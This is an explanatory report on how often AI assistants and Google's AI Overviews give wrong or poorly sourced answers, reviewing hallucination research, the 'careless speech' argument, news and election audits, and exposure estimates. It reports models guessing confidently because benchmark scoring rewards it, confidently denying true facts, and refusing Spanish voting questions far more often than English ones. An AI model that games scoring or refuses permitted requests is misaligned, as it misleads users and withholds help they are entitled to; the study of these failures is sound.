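# Small Unintended Errors by AI Assistants and Their Cumulative Harm to Public Knowledge

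## Why small errors by trusted assistants might matter

AI assistants are chatbots and search summaries that answer questions in their own words instead of only listing sources. Examples include ChatGPT and AI Overviews, the summaries that Google began placing at the top of its results page in 2024. Most of their answers are right, but some are unintentionally wrong. Researchers disagree about whether these mostly minor mistakes add up to real damage to what the public knows and whom it trusts.

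In an ordinary example from late 2025, Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, saw a news story saying that the wrestler Hulk Hogan's wife might sue over his death. Punwasi had not heard that Hogan was dead, so he asked Google when it had happened. The AI Overview read, "There are no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased." A Daily Mail article headlined "Mystery Deepens Over Hulk Hogan's Death" appeared below it. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article that the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted in 2026, opens with this episode and also reports a test that found AI Overviews accurate about nine times in ten.

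Nobody had lied to Punwasi, and the mistake, trivial on its own, confused him only for a moment. But Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, and a product with anything like that error rate will constantly make mistakes of this size, often for people who have no contradicting headline in front of them. It is less obvious than it sounds whether these mistakes matter or not.

### Error, misinformation and disinformation

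An unintended error is a false, misleading or wrongly sourced statement that neither the maker of the assistant nor its user wanted. Disinformation is falsehood that someone spreads to deceive. Misinformation has two common meanings. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) quotes European Union policy, which reserves the word for false content "shared without harmful intent", such as a rumour that someone passes to family in good faith. Under that definition, nothing can be both misinformation and disinformation. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) follows a broader convention from communication research, in which misinformation is any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever the cause, and disinformation is the deliberate subset of it. The broader sense makes it easier to compare accidents with lies,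 because one word covers both and intent becomes a separate question. In this sense, the Hogan answer was misinformation and an unintended error, but not disinformation.

Some falsehoods begin as deliberate deceptions and become unintended errors when they are repeated. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota and ranked himself first. The Star reports that a day later, Google listed him first among tech journalists known for competitive eating. Germain planted the falsehood as a test, but Google did not want to repeat it, and an ordinary searcher would not have wanted to read it.

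### How a model comes to state a falsehood

Shao's main claim is that errors by language models, the programs that generate assistants' text, originate differently from human falsehoods. When people spread falsehoods, researchers look for a biased belief, a motive or a plan to deceive. On Shao's account, a language model has no beliefs or intentions. It produces likely words based on patterns in its training text, and the same process generates true and false sentences. Shao compares the weak points to holes in slices of Swiss cheese. One slice is the training data, with its gaps and biases, together with any material the system retrieves from the web. Another is the training process, which outsiders can hardly inspect. The last is the checking done before text reaches the reader, which handles subtle mistakes poorly because there is so much output and review costs money. An error gets through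 when the holes line up. In February 2025, for instance, AI Overviews presented as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers.

Shao also separates the supply of such errors (how systems generate them) from the demand (how people interpret and react to them). This distinction is useful because an error's origin does not by itself change its effect. Someone who believes that Hogan is alive holds the same false belief whether a tired editor or a language model wrote the sentence. The aftermath may differ, however. A model's error has no identifiable author or agenda, so people may be less likely to challenge it, and remedies such as fact-checking were developed for human sources. Shao also suggests that fluent machine text is persuasive, but presents this as a conjecture that still needs testing.

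Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace models' confident, plausible falsehoods, known as "hallucinations", to two stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate an enormous body of text. It learns spelling from patterns that recur throughout the text, but no pattern would let it infer a stranger's birthday, which may appear only once. They prove, in a simplified setting, that the error rate on such arbitrary facts after this stage should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear once, we should expect wrong answers on at least about a fifth of birthdays, even if the text contains no mistakes. Later training ought to teach the model to say "I don't know", but most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing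 for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right then earns a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero, so the scoring favours models that guess. If a wrong answer instead lost three points, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 75 percent confident.

The incentive to guess shows up in actual scores. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong, but it still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Web search reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, since a guess still scores better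 than no answer when the search doesn't settle the question. The Hogan answer fits this account only loosely. The right article was on the page, so the error looks more like misuse of a source than a guess made without one.

Sources disagree about whether such errors are inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the 2025 paper, says they are not, because a model can abstain when uncertain. Shao calls them structurally inevitable, and Wachter and colleagues take a similar view of the outputs that worry them. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an error. Abstention would prevent a wrong birthday, but not an answer in which every sentence is true and the one fact the reader needed is missing. Wachter and colleagues count those answers too.

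### The careless speech argument

The term "careless speech" describes plausible, confident output from a language model that contains subtle inaccuracies and whose harm is cumulative. To qualify, the text must respond to a factual question in a way that an average user would reasonably take as true, and it must have at least one of seven defects. These include making a plain factual mistake, drawing on a single school of thought, omitting vital context, giving no sign of uncertainty and summarising a linked source inaccurately. A survey of moral philosophy that covered only Western authors could qualify without containing a false sentence.

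Wachter and colleagues call language models "incidental truth tellers". A model tends to reproduce what its training text contains most often, and the result is often true because people repeat reliable information a great deal. But the most common statement can be wrong, especially on questions that are complex, disputed or recent. Human raters score answers during later training, which helps, though they also tend to prefer answers that sound assertive or match what they already think. This account is perhaps a little too pessimistic, since Kalai and colleagues note that later training does reduce the repetition of common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which are exactly the errors a model would make by repeating the most frequent statements.

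People are used to language coming from someone who understands and means it, and they assume the same of fluent text from a machine. They notice when an assistant is right and overlook its subtle errors. Companies print warnings, such as the small type under an AI Overview that tells users to double-check, but Wachter and colleagues think users easily miss them. The evidence they cite for these effects is suggestive at best, since it comes largely from psychology experiments on confident human speech and studies of raters' preferences. They call for more research into how strong the effects are and how far they generalise.

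Wachter and colleagues worry less about obvious blunders, which people can see, than about mistakes that only an expert would catch. For example, an early version of ChatGPT listed explicit consent as a necessary legal basis for processing personal data under the EU's data protection law. A data protection lawyer would know this is wrong, but the people most likely to ask a chatbot would not.

The argument becomes more speculative as it moves from individuals to society. The immediate harm is that one person is misinformed. The long-run harm is that knowledge degrades, as people copy careless text into websites and reference works on which developers train the next models. Knowledge also narrows, because a system that favours the most frequent account will pass on majority views far more often than minority ones. The authors' most vivid example predates chatbots. An American teenager who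 did not speak Scots wrote most of the Scots-language Wikipedia by swapping dictionary words into English sentences, and few people objected because few read the entries. In January 2024 the authors asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots and got something like English in a comic accent. They take this as a sign that the model had picked up the encyclopedia's mistakes, which is plausible, but they inferred the link and did not demonstrate it. For the wider decline, they rely on experiments in which image systems deteriorated after researchers trained them on their own output, and they expect text systems to behave similarly.

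The idea of careless speech draws heavily on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who gave the word "bullshit" a technical sense. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, while Frankfurt's bullshitter wants only to affect the audience and doesn't care whether the words are true. Frankfurt thought this indifference made bullshit a greater enemy of truth than lying. A model trained only to imitate text would fit that description fairly well, setting aside whether a program can want anything. Wachter and colleagues argue that real assistants fit it less well because developers also train them to be accurate, but accuracy is one goal alongside helpfulness, safety and commercial appeal, and no one has made it the overriding one. "Careless" describes this middle condition, and the carelessness belongs to the companies that make the design choices, not to the software. The political theorist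 Hyvönen had earlier used the same term for talk that aims to sow confusion and stall democratic debate. Wachter and colleagues' definition keeps the damage to shared truth but doesn't require that aim.

They propose that providers of language models should have a legal duty to minimise careless speech. Providers would align their models with reliable and varied sources, and report to public institutions and civil society on how they do so. They find that existing EU law imposes duties of truthfulness mostly on particular sectors, professions and state bodies, and seldom on private companies.

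The authors say that these harms "resist easy quantification" and compare them to environmental damage, which is neither immediate nor tangible to any one person. The comparison is fair, but environmental scientists eventually learned to measure pollutants, doses and effects. Until researchers can do the equivalent for these errors, they will be unable to distinguish slow harm from no harm.

### Four quantities and a comparison

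A first step in estimating the total harm is to split it into four factors that can be studied separately. Exposure is how many people see an answer, and how often. The error rate is the share of answers that are wrong. Uptake is the share of people shown a wrong answer who come to believe it. Severity is how much worse off someone is for believing it. To a first approximation, the total harm is the product of these four factors, so it stays small if any one of them is close to zero, however large the others are.

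Suppose a million people ask a question, one answer in ten is wrong, and one in five of the people who see a wrong answer believe it. Then 20,000 people hold a false belief. If the belief is that a wrestler is still alive, the combined harm is slight. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about severity, that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong figure for how much weight an elevator can carry.

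Much of the alarm about assistants is based only on the first two quantities, exposure and error rate. Oumi, the start-up that ran the accuracy test on AI Overviews, multiplied the two to estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The estimate assumes that a large share of searches bring up an overview and that test questions resemble real ones, which Google disputes. It doesn't account for whether people believe the wrong answers or what the consequences are. Punwasi would count toward the total, even though he probably didn't believe the answer, because he had just read about the possible lawsuit and could see the Daily Mail headline.

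Severity, exposure and uptake are also linked, and the careless speech argument depends on how. A gross error could do serious damage, but readers often reject it. A subtle one does little damage each time, but readers are less likely to reject it. Wachter and colleagues in effect assume that wide exposure and high uptake outweigh low severity. That could be true or false, since the structure of the argument doesn't determine the relative sizes.

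Even a reliable total would not show whether assistants make the public worse informed, because that depends on what people would have believed had they used another source, or none. Net harm is the harm from an assistant's errors minus the harm from the errors people would have met otherwise, and it can be negative. In Punwasi's case the older product would have been better, because a bare list of links would have shown him the headline without a denial above it. On other questions, people are already poorly informed. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite surveys in which the typical respondent in a rich country underestimates the share of the world's children who are vaccinated and overestimates extreme poverty. An assistant that gave the right vaccination figure nine times in ten would be more accurate than that respondent.

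### The case that assistants inform more than they mislead

Several experiments suggest that chatbots can improve people's political knowledge. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports research by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, prompted by concern that invented or biased chatbot output could misinform voters. Participants looked into political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and the researchers measured their beliefs before and after. With both tools, belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell. The gain was almost the same for each, even when the researchers had prompted the chatbot to be more persuasive.

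How much AI assistants appear to help people learn depends on what they are compared with. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, randomly assigned people to ChatGPT, Google Search or no outside help in two nationally representative survey experiments on US crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and about as much as Google users. Ash, Galletta and Opocher used a tougher baseline, the official voter guide for California's November 2024 referendums. Voters with access to BallotBot, a chatbot that drew on the guide, did better on in-depth questions and were less overconfident than voters who used a digital version of the guide.

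In a 2024 study in *Science*, summarised in Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a tailored conversation with a chatbot reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 20 percent on average among 2,190 Americans who believed one. The effect lasted at least two months. Fact-checkers rated 99 percent of a sample of the chatbot's claims as true. However, the researchers had told the chatbot to argue against the conspiracy, so the result is better evidence of what a chatbot can do with good instructions than of its effect in everyday use.

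These findings are hard to reconcile with a simple story of decline, but they conflict less with the careless speech argument than they first appear to. Most of them concern prominent public issues that much has been written about, and Kalai and colleagues would expect a model to get those facts right. An experiment on crime rates or vaccines would miss harm concentrated in obscure details, and a before-and-after test of one research session cannot detect a change that takes years.

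The philosopher Dan Williams extends the optimistic case beyond individual learning in an argument reported in Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage of a decade*. He builds on the journalist Dylan Matthews's description of language models as an "epistemically converging" technology, one that brings people's views of reality closer together after social media had pulled them apart. Williams expects those views to converge close to evidence and expert opinion. Wachter and colleagues fear nearly the same tendency, which they see as homogenisation. Which of them is right depends on the topic. Convergence can correct a mistake for many people at once if the common answer is right, but if that answer is wrong or one-sided, they will all be wrong in the same way, with fewer people around them who might point it out.

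## Audits of assistants: how often they are wrong and how seriously

Whether people gain or lose by converging on an assistant's answers depends partly on how often those answers are wrong. Researchers estimate this with audits, in which they ask several assistants a set of questions and grade the answers. One audit found clear factual errors in about 5 percent of answers, while another found serious problems in 45 percent, although the two covered many of the same products. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the auditors asked and what they counted as a fault.

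### The broadcasters' audit of news answers

The 45 percent figure comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit run by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and were not chosen to trip the assistants up. Each prompt began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, because the broadcasters wanted to see how the assistants handled their journalism.

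Then 271 journalists graded the answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They graded 2,709 answers to the shared questions, which the headline figures are based on, and 353 answers to local questions. They judged whether each answer was accurate, was supported by its sources, kept opinion apart from fact, attributed slanted views to the broadcaster, and gave a non-expert enough context. On each of these five criteria, they recorded no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it "could materially mislead the reader", and minor if it would not.

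An answer counted toward the 45 percent if it had a significant issue on any of the five criteria. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31 percent of answers, followed by accuracy (20 percent) and missing context (14 percent). With minor issues included, 81 percent of answers had at least one issue.

Gemini did far worse than the others overall. Journalists found a significant issue in 76 percent of its answers, compared with 37 percent for Copilot, 36 percent for ChatGPT and 30 percent for Perplexity. Nearly all of the gap came from sourcing, where Gemini's rate was 72 percent and no other assistant's exceeded 24 percent. Gemini often gave no link, or linked to a page that did not contain the claim. Rates of significant accuracy issues were similar for all four, at 18 to 22 percent. The EBU included misquotation in those rates. Without it, Gemini made significant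 factual errors less often than ChatGPT despite its worse overall result, according to the counts in the report's appendix. Such errors appeared in 94 of Gemini's 675 answers (14 percent) and 135 of ChatGPT's 678 (20 percent).

The same counts are less alarming across the whole set of answers. For factual accuracy alone, the journalists rated half of all answers completely accurate, 31 percent slightly inaccurate and 17 percent significantly inaccurate.

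Results also varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48 percent of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. Assistants did worst on stories that were changing or had recently changed, such as the death toll of the earthquake in Myanmar. Pope Francis died in April 2025, yet in late May ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope in at least one answer, and Copilot's answer included the date of his death. Another Copilot answer described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, based on a BBC article from 2006.

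The BBC had run its own smaller audit in December 2024 and found significant issues in 51 percent of answers. That figure is not comparable with the 45 percent, which covers many languages and outlets. On the BBC's answers alone, the rate fell from 51 to 37 percent in about six months. That looks like real improvement, but the evidence is weaker for accuracy. The rate of accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 percent, and the two rounds covered only 362 and 237 answers, so a six-point drop could be chance. The first round also used paid versions of some assistants while the second used free ones, which would hide some improvement. But the second round had fewer questions about breaking news, because the organisers had to settle the list further in advance, and this would exaggerate the improvement.

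The broadcasters have a stake in the results, since they compete with assistants for readers and used the report to call for regulation. Blind grading and a second check of every significant rating offer some protection against bias, but broadcasters still decided what counts as significant. The results also describe models from mid-2025, such as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced in the free ChatGPT by the time the report came out.

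### Google's AI Overviews

The EBU left out AI Overviews because Google often did not show one for current news questions. Oumi tested them for The New York Times with a very different design. It entered SimpleQA's questions as Google searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The Star reports that the share of correct answers rose from 85 to 91 percent.

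Over the same months the answers became harder to check. Oumi called an answer "ungrounded" if the linked websites did not completely support it, even if it was true. The ungrounded share of correct answers rose from 37 percent in October to 56 percent in February. Combined with the accuracy rates, this means that about 54 percent of all answers in October were both correct and fully supported by their links, compared with about 40 percent in February.

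Two of the errors show why grounding matters. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google's overview gave 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. The overview linked to a Facebook post with no opening date, a travel blog with an inexact one and a Wikipedia page that gave both years, so a reader who opened all three still could not have told which year was right. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview stated that there was no record of it. It linked to the organisation's own list, which includes Ma, so a reader could have found the mistake by opening that link.

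Google objected that SimpleQA, which its competitor OpenAI built, contains wrong answers and that its questions are unlike real searches. The first objection is reasonable, because a correct overview counts as an error if the answer key is wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a review of 99 physics questions from another well-known test, Humanity's Last Exam, in which reviewers found 16 incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. SimpleQA's questions are far easier, so its answer key is probably much more accurate. But the measured error rate is only 9 percent, so even two or three wrong answers per hundred in the key would account for a good part of it.

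The second objection is harder to assess. Real searches include many easier questions but also many vague or badly worded ones, so SimpleQA could make Google look either worse or better than it should. Google's own testing doesn't settle this. It found that Gemini 3 working alone gave incorrect information 28 percent of the time, and the company says only that AI Overviews do better because they draw on search results.

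Another weakness is that Oumi used an AI system to grade the answers, as companies generally do when there are thousands of them. A grader that mislabels right and wrong answers equally often will overstate a low error rate, because there are many more right answers to mislabel than wrong ones. If it mislabels 3 percent of each, for example, a true error rate of 6.4 percent would be measured as 9 percent. The improvement from October to February is more trustworthy than the error rate for either month, since the same grader would make much the same mistakes both times.

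Grading errors make other audits less precise too. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one verifiable factual error, such as a wrong date or number, in about 30 percent of answers to news questions. Forum AI adjusted its AI judges until they agreed with a consensus of human experts 86 percent of the time. That agreement rate is high for the field, but the judges still differ from the experts about one time in seven, so the 30 percent figure is only approximate.

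### Voters' questions and the day's news

Two audits from 2026 use questions closer to those people actually ask. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) covers 63 close races in the US midterm elections. Researchers commissioned by the nonprofit took questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and AI Overviews. They had collected 151,872 answers by late October.

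In a sample from October, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote included a fact that was wrong or out of date. The researchers judged that 5.9 percent could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. Across questions of all kinds, including those about candidates and their policies, 5.1 percent of answers had a clear factual error, and 10.9 percent had a clear error or a misleading claim.

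On voting questions, the error rate depended more on the assistant than on the question. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. In one case Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have missed the chance to register. In three states, 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. If an audit counted only false statements, those refusals would appear harmless.

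These are interim results, and the full methodology was not due until the final report in November. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the US broadcaster NPR, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

News from the same day is a harder test because a model's training text can't include it. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a February 2026 audit in which researchers wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day reporting by six BBC regional services and put each question to six chatbots. The three best models got 94 to 96 percent right. Average accuracy was 79 percent in Hindi and between 89 and 91 percent for each of the other five services.

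The researchers also sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39 percent of them, the chatbot had failed to find a relevant source. In another 33 percent, it had found a page on the same subject that gave different facts, which the researchers call source divergence. Chatbots that found the right article nearly always drew the right answer from it. In one case of source divergence, a BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7 percent, but a chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10 to 12 percent, and answered 10 percent. The researchers counted this as an error because it didn't match the BBC article, but that doesn't establish that the BBC's figure is correct. Some source divergence may be ordinary disagreement between sources.

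High scores in this audit depended heavily on how the questions were asked. When the researchers removed the multiple-choice options and let the chatbots answer freely, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points. Ordinary users never supply four options that include the right answer, so the lower scores are more realistic. The researchers also changed one detail in some US and Canadian questions so that each rested on a false premise. Four leading models that had scored 88 to 96 percent on the normal questions scored between 19 percent (GPT-5) and 70 percent (Grok 4) on the altered ones. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80 percent of the false premises but gave the right final answer only 55 percent of the time.

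Assistants also make the opposite error of denying something true. When broadcasters in the EBU audit asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called the idea a misconception and suggested that the user might be thinking of a film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. Like Punwasi, anyone who sincerely asked that question would have started with a true belief and been confidently told it was wrong.

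### One try or many

Most audits test each question only once, but an assistant may give a different answer the next time. The Star notes that Google can produce an accurate overview and an inaccurate one for the same query seconds apart. The average over many tries is a fair summary of the risk to a single user, but it doesn't show how errors are spread across a population. An error rate of 5 percent could mean that one in twenty people gets a bad answer to any given question, or that everyone gets a bad answer to the same one question in twenty.

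For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the replies by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The chatbots were reliable on many questions, and none repeated the central falsehoods about some of the more sensitive political topics. Recurring faults included presenting outdated figures and rules as current. Several chatbots also described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. This second fault is close to what Wachter and colleagues call careless speech, since each sentence may be true somewhere but still misinform the reader.

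Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims that were circulating online. Several gave misinformation both before and after the charity published its fact checks. So published corrections do not reliably appear in an assistant's answers, even when it can search the web.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks come in sets of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86 percent.

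Chance could explain much of the drop. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with its misses scattered at random, will get four tries in a row right only 89 percent of the time. The 86 percent also doesn't describe everyday use, because the researchers built each family around a task that at least one model in a test panel had already failed, and they favoured failures that would strike people as absurd. In addition, 73 percent of the wrong answers involved reading images, which has little to do with election deadlines or museum dates. Still, a model that can answer a question correctly may not do so every time, so checking an assistant once and finding it right is weaker evidence of its reliability than it seems.

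### Why "45 percent" and "9 percent" measure different things

The EBU and Oumi audits counted different things as faults, so their figures of 45 percent and 9 percent are not estimates of the same error rate.

| Questions | What counts as a fault | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| News, mid-2025 | Any issue, however minor | 81% |
| News, mid-2025 | Any significant issue, including sourcing | 45% |
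| News, mid-2025 | Significant inaccuracy, including misquotation | 20% |
| Short factual questions, February 2026 | Wrong, or right but not fully supported by its links | 60% |
| Short factual questions, February 2026 | Wrong | 9% |
| How to vote, October 2026 | Wrong or outdated on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| How to vote, October 2026 | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

The 60 percent combines the answers Oumi judged wrong with those it judged correct but ungrounded. Google's overviews do worse than the assistants in the broadcasters' audit if sourcing faults count, and better if only factual errors count. The comparison is inexact, because Oumi marked down any answer whose links did not completely support it, while the EBU reserved its top category for serious sourcing failures. Even so, the choice of whether to count sourcing faults changes the result more than most differences between products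 do.

Even with sourcing problems excluded, the EBU's figure is 20 percent and Oumi's is 9 percent. The difference could partly reflect the questions, since a SimpleQA answer depends on one settled fact, whereas an account of why the United States bombed Yemen contains dozens of statements about events that were still unfolding. The models in the EBU audit were also older, and human journalists may well be stricter than an AI grader working from a key. Nobody has had the same graders assess answers to both sets of questions, so it is impossible to say how much each factor contributes.

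Combining sourcing faults and false statements in one percentage makes it hard to tell how much misinformation people are getting. Someone who asks when a museum opened and gets the right year isn't immediately harmed by a bad link. But the bad link leaves them without a way to catch the next error, and it can hurt a newspaper's reputation by crediting it with something it never published.

### How auditors grade seriousness

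The EBU and Innovating for the Public Good both separate serious faults from trivial ones, but they define "serious" differently. The EBU's journalists judged how far an answer would mislead a reader, not whether being misled would matter. Under that definition, naming a dead pope as the current one is a significant inaccuracy, although hardly anyone would be harmed by it. Perplexity's statement that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law does not regulate it, belongs in the same category and could change a couple's plans.

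Innovating for the Public Good graded answers by whether they could lead someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. By this standard, more than half of the wrong answers about voting were unlikely to make anyone lose their vote. This scale is more useful for estimating harm, but it works only where the auditors know what the reader is trying to do. That is easy to know for voting, but people ask about climate change or Viktor Orbán for too many different reasons.

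Which?, a British consumer organisation, found that Copilot misleadingly said passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed, and that ChatGPT described travel insurance as mandatory for visits to the Schengen countries, which it is not for UK residents. A passenger who buys a second ticket expecting a refund could lose hundreds of pounds. A traveller who buys insurance that isn't required loses the price of the policy, but may still benefit from the cover. Both answers misstate a travel rule, and they would be hard to tell apart on a scale based only on distance from the truth.

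### How often people get things wrong

The net harm from assistants' errors also depends on how often the alternatives are wrong, but the EBU's journalists did not grade any answers written by people. Their report says only that all media organisations occasionally make errors of this type and have robust processes for correcting them.

Older research suggests that newspaper errors are more than occasional. Scott Maier, a journalism scholar, asked people who had served as sources for stories in fourteen US newspapers to check those stories for mistakes. His *Accuracy Matters* (2005) reported that they found errors in 61 percent of local news and feature stories. A follow-up, *Setting the Record Straight* (2007), found that newspapers had published corrections for only about 2 percent of the factually flawed articles it examined. In 2005 the journal *Nature* had experts compare 42 pairs of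 science entries from Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica without knowing which was which. The experts found about four inaccuracies per entry in Wikipedia and three in Britannica, but only four serious errors in each across the whole set. Britannica disputed the method and the results.

Maier's result does not show that newspapers are less accurate than assistants, because his sources counted matters of emphasis and omission as well as plain mistakes, and they were judging stories about themselves or their own work. His figure also counts stories with at least one error, not individual false statements. If a story contains thirty checkable statements and each has a 3 percent chance of being wrong, about 60 percent of stories will contain at least one error, which is consistent with Maier's result. The same arithmetic applies to long answers from assistants, which is one reason to expect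 worse figures for news explanations than for SimpleQA.

These studies show that assistants should be compared with other sources rather than with perfection, and that almost any source would look bad if its flawed answers were counted. They cannot show which source is better. To test that, graders would need to rate answers from assistants, newspapers and ordinary web searches on one scale, without knowing which was which. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, made a similar comparison for one narrow subject and reported that chatbots avoided spreading falsehoods better than search engines did, while AI summaries fared worse. No equivalent exists for the everyday errors that make up most of the audits.

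### The missing readers

Audits grade answers whether or not anyone reads them. The EBU's total gives a question that millions of people ask the same weight as one that hardly anyone asks. Autocomplete suggestions bring an audit closer to what people actually ask, because Google bases them on real searches, but they don't show how many voters saw the wrong deadline for Michigan.

The audits also don't measure whether readers believe the errors. The EBU's journalists reported that checking one answer properly could take several hours. Ordinary readers won't do that, but they can catch some errors using what they already know, which no audit records. Most people who asked about the pope in May 2025 would have heard that Francis had died, and would have dismissed the wrong answer. Someone who asked what year the Marley museum opened would have had no reason to doubt the wrong answer of 1987.

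## Usage data and surveys: how many people meet the errors and how many check

To estimate how many people wrong AI answers mislead, researchers need to know how many people see the answers as well as the error rate. The most widely repeated figure, Oumi's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, is a calculation, not a count of answers that users saw. Surveys and browsing records show more about who reads AI answers and what they do next.

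### The errors-per-hour estimate

Google handles five trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. If every search produced an overview and 9 percent of overviews were wrong, as in Oumi's February test, Google would give about 51 million wrong answers an hour. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* applies the error rate to all searches in this way. TechSpot does the same with a 10 percent error rate and gets 57 million. But many searches produce no overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumes that half of searches produce one and estimates 225 billion wrong summaries a year, or about 26 million an hour.

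The search total is the most straightforward of the three inputs. It is Google's own figure, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Answers Over 5 Trillion Searches Per Year* (2025) notes that it came from internal data from January 2025. Google said "more than 5 trillion", so the current total is probably higher.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) found an overview in 18 percent of searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran 5,000 real users' queries from a public dataset in December 2025 and got an overview for 51.5 percent. *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) reports more recent estimates from two web analytics companies, about 43 percent from Similarweb and 48 percent from Semrush. Chandler's assumption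 of half was therefore reasonable for 2026, though it would have been much too high a year earlier.

| Share of searches with an overview | Error rate | Wrong answers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| All (assumed) | 10% | 57 million |
| All (assumed) | 9% | 51 million |
| Half (assumed) | 9% | 26 million |
| 43% (Similarweb's estimate, July 2026) | 9% | 22 million |
| 18% (Pew's panel, March 2025) | 9% | 9 million |

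The error rate is the weakest input to the estimate. Oumi measured it only on SimpleQA's questions, and many Google searches are nothing like them. People look for a particular website, a product or a nearby shop, and it isn't clear what a 9 percent error rate would mean for such searches. Overviews are less common there, which reduces the problem a little. Grossman and colleagues got an Overview for 94.6 percent of complex questions taken from Reddit, but for only 17.4 percent of shopping keywords.

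People also search for popular facts far more often than obscure ones, and models tend to get popular facts right. The error rate in actual searches could therefore be well below the error rate on benchmarks, but nobody outside Google has the data to check.

### Why exposure to answers is not exposure to errors

Multiplying the share of searches that show an overview by the average error rate gives the right total only if overviews are equally common on easy and hard questions. Suppose half of searches are easy questions, where 2 percent of overviews are wrong, and half are hard ones, where 16 percent are. The average error rate is 9 percent. If Google shows overviews for 90 percent of the easy questions and 10 percent of the hard ones, half of all searches get an overview, and the multiplication predicts 4.5 wrong answers per hundred searches. The true number is 1.7. If Google instead showed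 overviews for 10 percent of the easy questions and 90 percent of the hard ones, the prediction would still be 4.5, but the true number would be 7.3.

Google seems to withhold overviews on some of the harder material. Grossman and colleagues tested searches that were trending in December 2025 and got an overview for 8.1 percent of them. The rate was 4.8 percent for topics that had begun trending within the previous five days and 12.7 percent for older ones. The broadcasters' audit found that assistants did worst on fast-changing stories, so withholding overviews there probably prevents many errors. But Google does not withhold them on every sensitive topic. Overviews appeared for 93.8 percent of searches asking what individual members of Congress and recent runners-up were known for.

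The safeguard for breaking news also has gaps. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, people were already searching for who had won, and an overview named Paul as the winner. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account said he had won. Because the search was trending, this mistake could have reached far more people than a wrong museum date.

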